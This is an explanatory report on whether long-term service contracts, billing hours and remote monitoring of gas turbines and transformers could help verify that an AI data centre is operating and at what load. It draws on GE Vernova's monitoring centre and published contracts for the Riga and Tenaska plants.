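# Turbine and transformer service contracts as evidence that an AI data centre is running

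## Service agreements, remote monitoring and the question of actual use

Gas turbines and large power transformers help supply data centres with electricity. A gas turbine burns fuel to drive a generator, and a transformer changes the voltage of power on its way from the generator or the grid to the user. The manufacturer, known in the trade as the original equipment manufacturer (OEM), often stays involved long after delivery through a long-term service agreement. Under this multi-year contract, the manufacturer or another service firm maintains the machine, usually for fees tied to how much the machine is used.

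Service agreements matter to the oversight of artificial intelligence because they may help show whether a large AI data centre is operating. Sales records show only that somebody bought equipment. An engineer who overhauls the data centre's turbine every few years, or monitors its readings remotely, learns a good deal more, but it is less clear exactly how much more and whether an outsider could rely on it.

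### What the machines do for a data centre

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor squeezes air, burners mix it with natural gas and ignite it, and the hot gas flows through rows of blades and turns a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the hot exhaust boils water for a separate steam turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same fuel. Manufacturers sell heavy-duty turbines, designed for power stations, and smaller aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines and are faster to install and start.

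A plant with a single large gas turbine could power one or several big AI data centres, which draw hundreds of megawatts (MW). Cook (2026), in *GE Vernova's HA Gas Turbine Fleet Achieves Operational Milestone*, described a combined-cycle plant at Kırklareli in Türkiye that began commercial operation in May 2026. It has one heavy-duty gas turbine and a steam turbine, and a capacity of 852 MW. Most data centres still take their power from the grid, but some developers now build on-site generation, partly because a grid connection can take years.

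A transformer consists of coils of wire around an iron core, usually in a tank of oil, and has no engine. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the other coil, and the ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of the voltages. Long-distance lines run at a hundred thousand volts or more because high voltage wastes less energy in the wires, while servers need a few hundred volts at most. A large transformer at the site's substation lowers the voltage most of the way, and smaller ones near the server halls lower it the rest of the way. Only some sites have their own turbines, and those sites generally need transformers too, so nearly all the power that a large AI data centre uses passes through a transformer.

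### Why manufacturers earn so much after delivery

The gas that reaches the first rows of blades in a modern turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal they consist of. The blades survive because cooling air flows through channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields the surface. They still wear out. The metal stretches slowly under load, the coating flakes, and every start and stop heats and cools the parts and can open cracks. So at set intervals, typically after tens of thousands of hours of steady running, the owner has to shut the turbine down, open the casing, and replace or refurbish the hot parts. The trade calls such a shutdown an outage. (Hard running brings it forward, and contracts often express this in "factored fired hours", which weight each hour by the wear it causes.)

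Few companies can supply those parts for the newest models. Mark Nelson, who runs the consultancy Radiant Energy Group, told Fortune that only a handful of companies can make the most efficient gas turbines. Independent service firms repair and sell parts for older models, often at lower prices, but owners of newer ones usually have to go back to the manufacturer.

GE Vernova, the American company that took over General Electric's power business in 2024, gets most of its Power segment's revenue from services, a category that includes spare parts. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, services brought in $13.1 billion of the segment's $19.8 billion in 2025, or about two thirds. Gas accounted for $16.0 billion of the total, but the segment also covers nuclear, hydro and steam equipment, so the services share for gas alone may differ. GE Vernova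 (2026) told investors in January that its backlog of Power services had reached $70 billion, out of roughly $94 billion of contracted work in the segment.

GE Vernova reports that customers with long-term service agreements for power plants generally pay by use (per hour, for example) or when a major maintenance event falls due. The company must therefore forecast how much each customer will use its turbine over the life of the contract, mainly from past use. Errors in the forecast make its revenue figures wrong, so the company has a commercial reason, independent of regulation, to track running hours.

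GE Vernova tracks how long its turbines run. At the end of 2025 it counted 126 installed turbines of its HA class, its largest, with about 3.6 million operating hours between them. In May 2026 GE Vernova (2026) announced that the fleet had grown to 128 and had passed 4 million hours. Taken at face value, these figures imply some 400,000 hours in under five months, or around nine tenths of the maximum possible for that many turbines. The figures are rounded, so the true fraction could easily be ten percentage points lower. The company could hardly publish such a total without counts from the individual plants, but outsiders see only the total and cannot tell from it how long any one turbine ran.

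Transformers need less maintenance than turbines because they burn no fuel and have hardly any moving parts. A good one can last thirty or forty years. Maintenance consists of sampling the oil and checking the insulated terminals, the cooling equipment and the tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage. The owner's staff or a local contractor can do most of it. GE Vernova's Electrification segment, which includes its transformers, earned $2.2 billion of its $9.6 billion in revenue from services in 2025, a little under a quarter. The segment also sells switchgear and software, so this figure is only a rough guide to transformers. It is more informative that GE Vernova places its long-term service agreements in its Power and Wind segments, and not in Electrification.

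### The ties that outlast a sale

A manufacturer can stay involved with a machine it has sold by supplying parts and overhauls, stationing engineers on site, and monitoring the machine remotely. GE Vernova's sales page for plant owners, *Flexible gas plant long-term service agreements*, offers a package that can include all three, along with outage planning. The monitoring software warns of trouble with the equipment. Customers choose how much service they want, from basic maintenance to having GE Vernova run the plant.

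A turbine's blades don't wear out if it never burns fuel, so an order for a new set of hot-section parts is decent evidence that the turbine has been running. The interval between overhauls gives a rough average of its use over years, but parts orders and overhauls are poor guides to whether it ran last month. Owners also stock spares in advance, and they may buy from an independent service firm, in which case the manufacturer may have no record of the order. Transformers provide almost no evidence of this kind, since one can carry a heavy load for decades without needing a major part.

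Engineers on site see the machine at a known address, whereas a shipping document cannot guarantee that it is there. Turbine manufacturers send engineers for installation, the first start and outages, and some customers pay to keep one at the plant permanently. A transformer manufacturer's staff usually come to assemble and test the unit, and after that perhaps only when something goes wrong.

**Remote monitoring** is the most informative of the three. Sensors on the turbine measure temperatures, vibration, speed and electrical output, and send the readings (telemetry) to engineers elsewhere, who look for faults. The same readings show whether the turbine is running and how hard. Cook reported that the maintenance agreement for the Kırklareli plant is meant to improve "asset visibility" as well as reliability. Manufacturers also sell monitoring for transformers, mostly of oil temperature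 and of the gases that failing insulation releases into the oil. But it is an optional extra, and the readings often go only to the owner's control room.

The manufacturer of a new heavy-duty turbine will often have all of these ties at once, while a transformer's manufacturer may have none after the warranty ends. If any tie lasts longer, it is probably monitoring.

Even among turbines, coverage is patchy. GE Vernova has about 7,000 gas turbines installed worldwide, and about 1,800 of them are under long-term service agreements. Owners of the rest may still buy parts from the company or hire it for single jobs. Coverage is better for newer turbines, which matter more here because most turbines at AI data centres are new. GE Vernova says each HA turbine that enters service now typically comes with a long-term maintenance contract. But many data centre turbines are not HA machines. Utility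 Dive reported that the rush for data centre power favours aeroderivative turbines in the short term, and these may not typically come with such contracts.

GE Vernova's service agreements generally run for 5 to 25 years, and those on its gas turbines have about ten years left on average. Other manufacturers sign agreements of similar length. Mishra (2026), in *NLNG awards Baker Hughes 13-year gas turbine services contract*, reported that Baker Hughes, an American maker of energy equipment, will service the turbomachinery at Nigeria LNG's gas liquefaction plant on Bonny Island for 13 years.

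### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a data centre "has" a turbine, they could mean any of the following:

1. The machine exists.
2. The machine runs.
3. The machine carries a certain load, meaning the electrical power it delivers at a given moment, in megawatts.
4. The load is AI computing.

Suppose a developer buys a 40 MW aeroderivative turbine for a planned AI data centre, and a government official obtains the invoice and the delivery note. These are good evidence that the turbine exists, but they don't show whether it is powering the data centre. The building may be a year late, with the turbine in a warehouse. The developer may have installed the turbine only as backup for the grid supply, or sold it to a factory, which is plausible when new turbines are scarce. Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025) reported that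 in May 2025 GE Vernova was already taking orders for 2028 and 2029.

A backup turbine can be mistaken for one that regularly powers the site. It is connected at a real AI data centre and staff start it periodically to test it, so an inspector could find it running even though it supplies almost none of the site's electricity over a year. Diesel generators provide most backup power today, but GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects smaller gas-fired units to take over some of that work at data centres, according to Utility Dive.

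A turbine's running hours don't measure its load. A 40 MW turbine could run for a month at 10 MW or at 38 MW and log the same number of hours. Distinguishing the two requires readings of its output or of the fuel it burned.

The step from load to AI computing is the hardest, because nothing in a turbine or a transformer depends on what the electricity is for. The owner could be using thirty-eight megawatts to train a language model, serve web pages or mine cryptocurrency, or could be selling it to the grid. An excellent service record under the Nigerian contract would show heavy use of the machines on Bonny Island, but those machines are used to liquefy natural gas. To link a load to AI, an investigator needs evidence from outside the power equipment, such as what chips the building contains.

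A data centre can run on grid power, so a turbine that has been off for six months does not show that the data centre beside it was idle.

### Why anyone wants to know

Some rules on advanced AI depend on how much computing a developer uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Stricter proposals would cap the computing at particular sites, or have countries declare their large data centres to one another. Such rules are only as effective as the checks on compliance, and the obvious checks, such as inspecting the chips or the software, require access that companies and governments are reluctant to give. Electricity use is an attractive alternative to check because all computing requires power. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so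 a hundred thousand of them need about 70 MW, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. An operator can give a data centre an uninformative name and keep its customers secret, but the site still needs that power, and some company probably maintains the machines that provide it.

In May 2026 GE Vernova said that cloud giants and other data centre developers accounted for about 20% of its total gas turbine contracts. It did not specify whether it measured that share by number of turbines, capacity or value. A year earlier the company had linked about a third of its reservations to data centres, Axios reported, but reservations are only one part of its contracts, so the two figures do not show a decline.

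A reported equipment contract may also be only a reservation. GE Vernova (2026) reported signing 24 gigawatts (GW) of gas equipment contracts in the last quarter of 2025, but only 3 GW were firm orders. The other 21 GW were slot reservations, which hold a customer's place in the production queue. By July 2026, the company had 53 GW on order and 63 GW reserved, and it had shipped 3 GW in the quarter (Turbomachinery International, 2026). Many of the turbines behind the 20% figure therefore have not been built yet, and their service agreements have presumably not been signed.

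## What a service contract reveals: the Riga power plant agreement of 2025

Few service contracts for gas turbines are public, and one of the fuller ones covers an ordinary power plant in Latvia. On 5 December 2025 Latvenergo, the state-owned electricity company, hired a Swiss subsidiary of GE Vernova to maintain two gas turbines for ten years at Riga TPP-2, a plant outside the capital that supplies electricity and heat. The turbines are 9FBs, an older heavy-duty model than the HA. Latvian law requires companies like Latvenergo to publish procurement documents, and Article 7 of Latvenergo's *Maintenance and Services Agreement for TPP-2 Gas Turbines* (2025) exempts that publication from its confidentiality requirement.

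A private data centre developer would have no such duty to publish, so the Riga contract has to serve as a substitute for agreements that outsiders cannot read. It should be a fairly good substitute for a data centre with its own heavy-duty turbines, because turbines wear out in the same way whatever the electricity is for, and much of the wording looks like a standard form that GE Vernova adapts to each customer.

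The published text is eighteen pages of general terms. The special terms and all the appendices are confidential, including the maintenance plan, the description of the monitoring system, the prices, and the formulas for counting hours and starts. A reader can therefore work out who may hold the data and whom they may tell, but not which sensors GE Vernova reads or how often.

### Paying by the hour

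Article 4 gives an indicative price of €50,553,731. The amount Latvenergo actually pays depends on how many hours each turbine runs. The indicative price is based on past load data and a projection of future load, so GE Vernova presumably began the contract with a good idea of how the plant had run and how its owner expected to run it.

The price averages about €2.5 million per turbine per year for two turbines over ten years. Someone who knew the hourly rates could calculate the operating hours from a year's payments. But the rates are confidential, so an outsider can't tell from the price alone how much the turbines run. GE Vernova does need a count of those hours to invoice correctly.

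The count of hours should be fairly trustworthy, because Latvenergo pays GE Vernova more when it is higher, which gives the two companies opposite interests in it. An owner who understated the hours would also postpone the inspections that keep blades from breaking, and engineers might notice the extra wear when they opened the casing. An AI developer who wanted to hide how much its turbines ran would face the same obstacles, unless the manufacturer helped.

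The contract measures wear in factored fired hours and in factored starts, which are start-and-stop cycles weighted in a similar way. Inspections fall due after a set number of either, or on a calendar date. According to *Cyclic Peaking and Starting Factors* (2012), a note by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, GE counts hours and starts separately, and maintenance is due at whichever limit the turbine reaches first.

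Manufacturers often combine running hours and starts into "equivalent operating hours", in which each start adds a fixed number of hours. *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, from the British engineering institute TWI, puts the combustor inspection at 8,000 equivalent hours and the hot-section inspection at 24,000 for most makes. When PJM estimated maintenance costs, it counted each start as ten hours for industrial turbines and five for aeroderivative ones. At ten hours per start, a reading of 8,000 could mean almost 8,000 hours of steady running, or 4,000 hours of running and 400 starts. Separate counts are therefore better evidence that a turbine ran, and an investigator who obtains a maintenance record would first need to know which unit it uses.

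### The same count at 40% load and at full load

The Riga formula for factored hours is in a confidential appendix. GE's general method is public, however. Since 1989 the company has issued a guide with the title *Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine Operating and Maintenance Considerations*, better known by its number, GER-3620. GE Vernova's *Best practices* page still offers the guide to turbine owners. Luke Williams, a consultant to owners of older GE turbines, gave the formula from the 2021 revision in an article on how much life the hot parts and rotors of such turbines have left:

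factored hours = K × Af × Ap × t

Here t is the number of hours the turbine ran. K accounts for water or steam that the operator injects into the turbine, and is normally 1 without injection. Af accounts for the fuel and is 1 for natural gas. Ap accounts for load. If the turbine ran in several ways during the year, the operator calculates each part separately and adds the results.

The load factor shows how hard the turbine worked when it ran above its normal full load, which engineers call base load. Some turbines can briefly exceed base load by burning hotter. At 100°F above the normal firing temperature, each hour counts as six for the hot parts, so 8,000 factored hours could come from as few as 1,333 hours of running.

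Below full load, the factor stays at 1. According to Williams's *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*, GE accepts that cooler running may help the parts last longer but gives no credit for part-load operation. This is because operators reduce a modern turbine's output by partly closing adjustable vanes at the compressor inlet. Less air enters, so the turbine needs less fuel to reach the same temperature. The power can therefore fall a good deal while the first rows of blades stay about as hot as before. Keeping the exhaust hot also suits the steam turbine of a combined-cycle plant and helps low-emission burners stay stable.

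Suppose, then, that a turbine runs for 8,000 hours in a year, about eleven months, on natural gas without injection:

- At full load, its factored hours are 1 × 1 × 1 × 8,000 = 8,000.
- At 40% load, they are also 1 × 1 × 1 × 8,000 = 8,000.

The same number of factored hours can correspond to very different amounts of electricity. *Gas Turbine and Combined Cycle Products*, an old GE Power Systems catalogue, lists an output of 412.9 MW for a combined-cycle plant with one 9FB. At that output for 8,000 hours, the plant would generate about 3.3 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours). At 40% output, or 165 MW, it would generate about 1.3 TWh over the same period. The difference of 248 MW is roughly what 350,000 H100 chips draw, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

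If Riga's confidential formula follows the guide, the hours on GE Vernova's invoices prove that the turbines ran, but they are very weak evidence of load, because a turbine could have run up those hours idling with almost no load. Faking a busy data centre this way would be expensive because of the wasted fuel, though perhaps not too expensive for a developer who expected to gain from it.

Williams thinks GE's method is too strict. At one American plant, which ran at 84% of full output on average because its customer could not take more steam, timers in the control system recorded how long the exhaust was cooler than at full load. After 19 months Williams concluded that the maintenance intervals could safely be 9% longer. (The article's figures imply slightly more, since they extend an interval of 200,000 hours to about 221,000.) If GE adopted such a credit, the count would reflect load,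 but only weakly and through temperature. The example is more useful for showing that the control system could record the difference as soon as somebody asked for it. An investigator who wants to know the load should therefore ask for control-system data rather than billing hours.

### Other records of load

An older contract contains more detail about the records a service agreement can produce. In June 1999 General Electric agreed to maintain six gas turbines at a plant that Tenaska, an American power company, was planning in Heard County, Georgia. The text became public as an exhibit to a securities filing, with blanks in place of the most sensitive figures. General Electric and Tenaska's *Long Term Parts & Long Term Service Contract* (1999) leaves out the formula for factored hours, but the formula for factored starts survived:

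factored starts = 0.5 × (cycles below 60% load) + (normal base-load cycles) + (an adjustment for trips)

A trip is a sudden automatic shutdown, and the adjustment for one depends on the load at that moment. So the count of starts, unlike the count of hours, contains some information about load, but it would rarely be much use for a turbine at an AI data centre. With four starts that year and no trips, the turbine in the example above would log four factored starts if it ran at full load and two if it ran at 40%. Tenaska paid nothing extra for the first 24 factored starts per turbine in a year, so the bill would include no starts charge in either case.

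There was a separate charge for long runs, which applied when a turbine averaged more than sixteen factored hours per factored start. The example turbine would average 2,000 hours per start at full load and 4,000 at 40%. Both are so far above sixteen that the charge could show little beyond the fact that the turbine ran almost continuously. (General Electric and Tenaska evidently expected a plant that started often, perhaps daily, to meet peaks in demand.)

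The performance guarantee is more informative. General Electric and Tenaska agreed on a target of 97% availability, with a payment of $200,000 for each percentage point above or below it, up to $600,000 a year. Availability is weak evidence of use, since a turbine on standby is also available. But the terms in the guarantee also include the energy that Tenaska's customer requested and the energy the plant delivered, both in megawatt-hours. Dividing the energy a plant delivered in a year by the hours it ran gives its average load. That average would cover all six turbines together, and it could hide a month at full power followed by a month of near-idling.

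To settle the guarantee, the plant also had to record every outage and every loss of capacity, with the time, duration, cause and percentage lost. A General Electric representative had to certify the record jointly with the plant. This makes it strong commercial evidence, because each signatory stood to lose money from the other's mistakes. General Electric's engineers also had access to the operating data and logs, and one of them visited at least once a month. The company could take away the worn parts it replaced, which would have given it physical evidence of use independent of Tenaska's records.

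The Riga contract guarantees the turbine's availability and limits its degradation, the gradual loss of performance as a turbine ages. The terms of both guarantees are confidential. A degradation guarantee makes little sense unless somebody measures the turbine's output or fuel efficiency from time to time, so GE Vernova very probably has some load data from Riga, though it is unclear how continuous those data are.

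There is much less evidence about what the electricity is for. Tenaska promised General Electric a redacted copy of its contract with the plant's electricity customer. At a data centre with on-site generation, the equivalent might be an agreement between the company that owns the turbines and the company that owns the servers. That agreement could link a turbine to a particular data centre, but the data centre's customers could still be using it for anything from AI training to photo storage.

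### Who may hold the data and who may name the owner

Under the published part of the Riga contract, GE Vernova "may" from time to time use a monitoring system made up of hardware, software and a connection to people who provide technical oversight. General Electric made a firmer promise to Tenaska, to monitor the turbines in real time throughout the contract at no extra charge. GE Vernova may well have made a similar commitment to Latvenergo in the confidential appendix on monitoring, but the general terms by themselves don't prove that live sensor data leave the plant.

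Two articles determine what GE Vernova may do with the data it collects. Article 7 protects confidential information, which mostly means information that one side labelled as confidential in writing when handing it over. Prices and the contract itself are the only information that counts as confidential without a label. It is therefore unclear whether Article 7 protects a stream of sensor readings. Latvenergo could label the whole stream in advance, and the special terms may already do that, but otherwise the article does not cover the readings.

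Article 18 covers the data more directly. It lets GE Vernova gather and use data on the performance of the parts, the turbines and the plant at its own discretion, but GE Vernova must not tell anyone outside its group of companies which owner a particular item of data relates to. This suits a manufacturer that wants to learn from its whole fleet. GE Vernova can publish combined totals, such as the operating hours of all HA turbines, and its engineers can compare Riga with similar plants. But somebody checking an AI rule needs to know which site the readings came from, so anonymous readings are of little use to them.

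On the contract's wording alone, GE Vernova could breach Article 18 if a government ordered it to report how long the Riga turbines ran last year and the report named the owner, Latvenergo. Article 7 allows a company to disclose information when required by law or valid legal process, but this exception lifts only the restrictions in Article 7. The ban on naming the owner is in Article 18, in a sentence that begins "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary" and has no legal exception of its own.

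The opposite reading is also arguable. Article 18 gives GE Vernova a right to use data for its own purposes, and the bar on naming limits that right. A company that answers a court order isn't using the data for its own purposes, so perhaps it doesn't rely on Article 18 and the limit doesn't apply. If the parties couldn't settle such a dispute themselves, arbitrators, normally in Stockholm, would decide it under Latvian law. Their decision is hard to predict.

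If a binding order required GE Vernova to name the plant, the company would probably have to comply, whether or not the exception in Article 7 applied. Under Article 19 each side promises to obey the laws that apply to the contract, and a private agreement generally doesn't excuse a company from a valid court order.

The bar on disclosure matters more when GE Vernova has no legal duty to help. For example, an international body that checks an AI agreement might have no legal power over manufacturers. If it asked how long the turbines at a certain site had run, GE Vernova could not answer under terms like these without the owner's permission. The owner could easily give permission, as Latvenergo can by waiving its rights under the contract in writing. A government that wants such evidence from its own data centres might require owners to sign a waiver.

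A few other details affect how useful the data would be to an investigator:

- Under Article 7, a company that has to disclose confidential information must first notify the other side and cooperate in attempts to keep it confidential. Unless the law forbids such a warning, the owner would hear about an investigation in advance.
- GE Vernova may share the data, with the owner's name, inside its corporate group. The Swiss subsidiary belongs to an American company, so American authorities might be able to get the data from the parent even though the plant is in Latvia.
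- The duties under Article 7 lapse two years after the contract ends or four years after the disclosure, whichever is later. If the contract runs its full term, most of them will end in December 2037. Article 18 survives the contract too, but with no end date, so GE Vernova could remain unable to name the owner long after the readings had stopped being confidential.

An outside body would also have no rights of its own under the contract, because the terms benefit only the two parties, with narrow exceptions for liability and nuclear use.

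### Export control and sanctions

Every transaction under the Riga contract depends on compliance with the export control laws of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Switzerland. Unless American law permits it, Article 14 also forbids Latvenergo from sending outside Latvia any American goods, software or technical data that GE Vernova supplies under the contract. GE Vernova may end the contract if there is a serious violation.

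The ban gives some support to the claim that equipment is at the location recorded in the paperwork. But it covers only what GE Vernova supplies under this contract, which excludes the two turbines already in place, and Latvenergo could move a part from one Latvian site to another without breaking it. The ban is also only a promise, and the published terms do not provide for inspections to enforce it. However, the contract requires Latvenergo to keep certain spare parts on site, and GE Vernova's engineers would probably notice if any were missing when they came for an outage.

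The contract is stricter about who owns the plant. Latvenergo confirms that it is the sole owner of the turbines and the site. It generally needs GE Vernova's written consent to transfer the contract to a company outside its group, and selling a controlling interest in Latvenergo would count as such a transfer. A manufacturer with terms like these would normally learn if a plant changed owners. That might help an investigator when a data centre belongs to a chain of companies with uninformative names.

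The contract also bars the customer from using the parts or services for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or in connection with any nuclear installation. Manufacturers are thus accustomed to asking customers for promises about what they do with the products. But none of these promises covers what the electricity powers, and an owner that began selling power to an AI company would not have to report it under the published terms.

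The sanctions clauses mainly require both companies to obey sanctions and to tell each other about violations. They refer to American lists, including the Entity List, which the United States also uses to restrict exports of advanced chips to named companies. GE Vernova has most of the detailed reporting duties. It must disclose its shareholders and board members and show where parts come from if Latvenergo asks, and it may not use goods from Russia or Belarus.

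Sanctions on the plant's owner may also force the manufacturer to stop sending engineers and parts, as happened in Russia after 2022, and monitoring may stop too. A government that sanctions an AI developer could therefore lose a source of evidence about whether the developer's data centre is still running.

### Terms that go back to 1999

Many of the terms that make the Riga contract informative are at least 25 years old. An earlier agreement between General Electric and Tenaska already included charges based on running hours and starts, remote monitoring, regular meetings about outages, and a ban on nuclear use. A verifier who asked a manufacturer for running hours would therefore be asking for data it already collects.

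The Tenaska contract also shows that a valid service contract is poor evidence that a turbine runs, even when the contract is long and the owner pays every bill on time. The Tenaska agreement was to last until each turbine had its first major inspection, after roughly 2,400 factored starts, or for thirty years if that came sooner. A turbine with 100 factored starts a year would reach the inspection in 24 years. One that hardly ever started would stay under contract for the full thirty. Tenaska would keep paying a fixed monthly fee for it, so the investigator needs the part of the bill that varies with use.

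The rules on disclosure differ more. The confidentiality article in the Tenaska contract had no exception for disclosure required by law, and its general clauses had no counterpart to Article 18. The export clause was also looser, forbidding exports that broke American law but not confining the goods to one country. Two contracts with different customers are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that an investigator can expect most service agreements for heavy-duty turbines to produce a count of hours and starts. The investigator would have to read each agreement to find out who may see that count.

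### Turbines outside such contracts

Many turbines have no such agreement with their manufacturer. About 5,200 of GE Vernova's gas turbines, or nearly three quarters, have no long-term service agreement with the company. At most that share is maintained by owners and independent service firms without GE Vernova, because an unknown number of those owners still buy parts or single jobs from it. The share without agreements is probably smaller when measured by capacity, because the newest turbines are the largest and usually come with a contract.

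Independent service firms vary widely in what they could know. NAES, an American company owned by the Japanese trading house Itochu, operates and maintains power plants for their owners and has more than 4,000 employees, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *Issue 78* (2024). A firm that staffs the control room can see the load at any moment, so it may know more than a manufacturer whose engineers visit for outages. A repair shop may see only the parts. In an advertisement in Combined Cycle Journal's *Issue 77* (2024), the repair company MD&A offered refurbished hot-section parts for a later version of the turbine in the Tenaska contract, as a cheaper alternative to new ones. Its technicians could judge how worn a blade was, but they could not tell from the wear alone which site it came from.

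Owners do part of the work themselves even under a full service agreement. At Riga, Latvenergo is responsible for running the turbines and for routine maintenance, such as changing filters and replacing sensors. An owner with enough skilled staff could take on much more and hire outsiders only for major repairs. The owner would then hold the most complete record of running hours, and no contractor would have a billing reason to dispute it.

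Aeroderivative turbines can have even weaker ties to their original manufacturer. *Issue 77* also featured the PE6000, a generating unit that the independent firm ProEnergy builds around a used engine core from a Boeing 747. The engine's manufacturer may not know that the engine now generates electricity or where it is.

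## What a monitoring centre sees: GE Vernova in Atlanta

Billing hours can show that a turbine ran, but only control-system data can show its load. GE Vernova collects this data from about a thousand power plants, mostly through its Monitoring & Diagnostics Center in Atlanta. General Electric started the centre in 1996, when remote monitoring used little more than a modem and a database. Ben Myers, who leads the centre, described how it works in *Scaling Asset Performance Management*, a GE Vernova webinar from shortly before April 2024.

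### From the sensor to the phone call

GE (2015) counted more than 100 physical sensors on one of its gas turbines, plus 300 "virtual" ones, values that software calculates from other readings. Cables carry the readings to the controller, the computer that adjusts the fuel and air. Because the controller acts on these readings, an owner who tampered with the sensors could wreck the turbine. Altering a copy of the data further along the path would be safer.

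That copy can leave the control system on a separate network, which *Mark VIe and Mark VIeS Control Systems Volume I*, the manual for a common GE controller, calls the monitoring data highway. Two routers limit which data can use the network. It leads to a collector at the plant, usually a computer called an on-site monitor, which stores the readings. GE Vernova had about 950 on-site monitors worldwide in 2024.

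The on-site monitor then sends the readings to a central database, over optical fibre at some sites and an old modem at a few others. GE Vernova moved this database from its own data centre to the cloud in about 2022. Up to 200 programs per machine analyse the readings, at intervals from five minutes to a day. One, a thermodynamic model of the turbine, runs every five minutes, according to Power Magazine's *How Monitoring and Diagnostics Centers Benefit the Power Industry*, an interview with two of the people behind the centre.

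When a program finds something odd, it puts an alert in a queue. A technician on one of three daily shifts takes the next alert, whichever plant it concerns, and first checks for a failed sensor, one of the most common faults. Harder cases go to specialists in combustion, compressors or other equipment, one of whom contacts the plant.

The monitoring centre sometimes finds a fault that the plant's operators haven't noticed. *Mission Critical* (Kellner, 2018), an article on GE's website, describes a call from Atlanta about a turbine bearing at a plant that seemed to be running normally. The operators were sceptical, but at the next scheduled maintenance they found that the bearing wasn't getting enough oil and was going to fail.

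Myers gave an example from the day before the webinar. An engineer in Atlanta saw heavy vibration while a customer was trying to start a steam turbine, and contacted the plant before it asked for help. A leaking valve had let steam turn the shaft at about 200 revolutions per minute, when a motor should have been turning it at about ten, and the shaft had rubbed and bent. Engineers who can work that out within hours could easily tell whether a turbine ran last night.

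They learn of a trip even sooner, because a small program on the on-site monitor sends the alarm directly instead of through the cloud, which could add minutes. The centre then aims to advise the plant within 20 minutes on what went wrong and whether it is safe to restart.

### What the readings include, and how often they arrive

GE tells owners of aeroderivative turbines that its customer portal will include temperatures, speeds and output in megawatts. The centre also tracks each turbine's heat rate, the fuel energy it uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Calculating a heat rate requires both the fuel flow and the output, so the centre must receive or estimate both for any turbine whose heat rate it tracks.

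The main readings differ in how much they reveal:

| Reading | Does it show that the turbine is running? | Does it show the load? |
|---|---|---|
| Power output | Yes | Yes, directly |
| Fuel flow | Yes | Yes, if the heat rate is known |
| Exhaust temperature | Yes | Only in combination with other readings |
| Speed | Yes | Hardly at all for a heavy-duty turbine |
| Vibration | Yes | Poorly |
| Starts and trips | Yes, with times | Hardly at all |

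A turbine's speed is a poor guide to its load. A heavy-duty turbine has to turn its generator at a fixed rate to keep the alternating current at the right frequency, so it turns just as fast at 40% load as at full load.

*On Accurate and Reliable Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Combustors* (Yan and Yu, 2019) gives the clearest account of how often GE stored readings. Yan and Yu worked for General Electric and had several years of data, sampled once a minute. The turbine they studied had 27 exhaust temperature sensors, the same number as its combustion chambers, so that an uneven temperature pattern could reveal a faulty burner.

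GE Vernova also collects readings once a second, and after a trip its engineers can examine data at millisecond intervals. Sensors that detect pressure waves in the burners produce so much data that the plant sends it in batches. A verifier who wanted to know a data centre's load would rarely need any of this, because one output reading a minute is enough to calculate the energy a turbine delivered in a day and to see when its load changed.

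### The size of the centre

In August 2018 GE reported that the centre covered 5,000 machines at more than 950 plants in 75 countries, and that their sensors sent 200 billion data points a day. By April 2024 GE Vernova was monitoring over 6,000 machines at more than 1,000 sites and reported 15 billion data points a day. In 2025 the announcement of GE Vernova's webinar *From insights to impact* gave figures of 30 billion data points a day and more than 700 terabytes of stored data.

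The 2018 count included readings that went to computers on the machines themselves, while the later ones seem to cover only what streams out of the plants, so the lower figures don't mean that the centre receives less data than it used to. The later counts also vary. During the 2024 webinar, a colleague of Myers looked up the previous day's total and found 45 billion, three times the figure Myers had just given.

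The totals also don't show how closely the centre follows any one turbine. Fifteen billion data points a day from 6,000 machines is about 30 per machine per second, which could come from 30 sensors read every second or 1,800 sensors read once a minute.

"Machines" also include steam turbines, generators and other plant equipment. In the Power Magazine interview, from the early 2020s, GE said the centre monitored 2,500 gas turbines, a few of them from other manufacturers. GE Vernova has about 7,000 gas turbines installed, so the centre probably covers around a third of them. Only 1,800 or so are under long-term service agreements, which suggests that some owners buy monitoring without a full agreement.

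Only about 40 engineers monitor the machines, and they handle over 40,000 alerts a year, or roughly seven per machine, so nobody in Atlanta follows any one data centre's turbine from day to day. A turbine that ran smoothly above the load limit its owner had agreed to would trigger no alert, because the programs look for faults. Evidence of the excess load would be in the database, but somebody would have to ask for it.

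### Checking the output against the fuel

If an investigator trusts the output reading, there is nothing to calculate, because the output is the load. If not, the fuel flow provides a second estimate:

output (MW) = fuel flow (kg/s) × energy in the fuel (MJ/kg) × 3,600 ÷ heat rate (kJ/kWh)

Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning*, published figures from a working 395 MW gas turbine that can serve as an example. On average it burned 39 pounds of gas a second, or 17.7 kg, with a heat rate of 9,267 kJ/kWh. Their figures for an operating point near full load imply that each kilogram of the gas held about 42.6 MJ, which is a little low for natural gas. The calculation is then:

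- 17.7 kg/s × 42.6 MJ/kg = 754 MW of heat
- 754 MW × 3,600 ÷ 9,267 = 293 MW of electricity

The turbine's recorded average output was 297 MW, so the two figures differ by a little over 1%. Much of that is probably rounding.

The owner might try to hide some of the computing at a data centre by changing the output reading from 297 MW to 185 MW. The fuel reading would still imply 754 MW of heat, so the turbine would appear to turn only 25% of the fuel's energy into electricity. In the published data, its efficiency never fell below 32.7%, even at low load. To make the false output reading plausible, the owner would also have to reduce the fuel reading by about a quarter.

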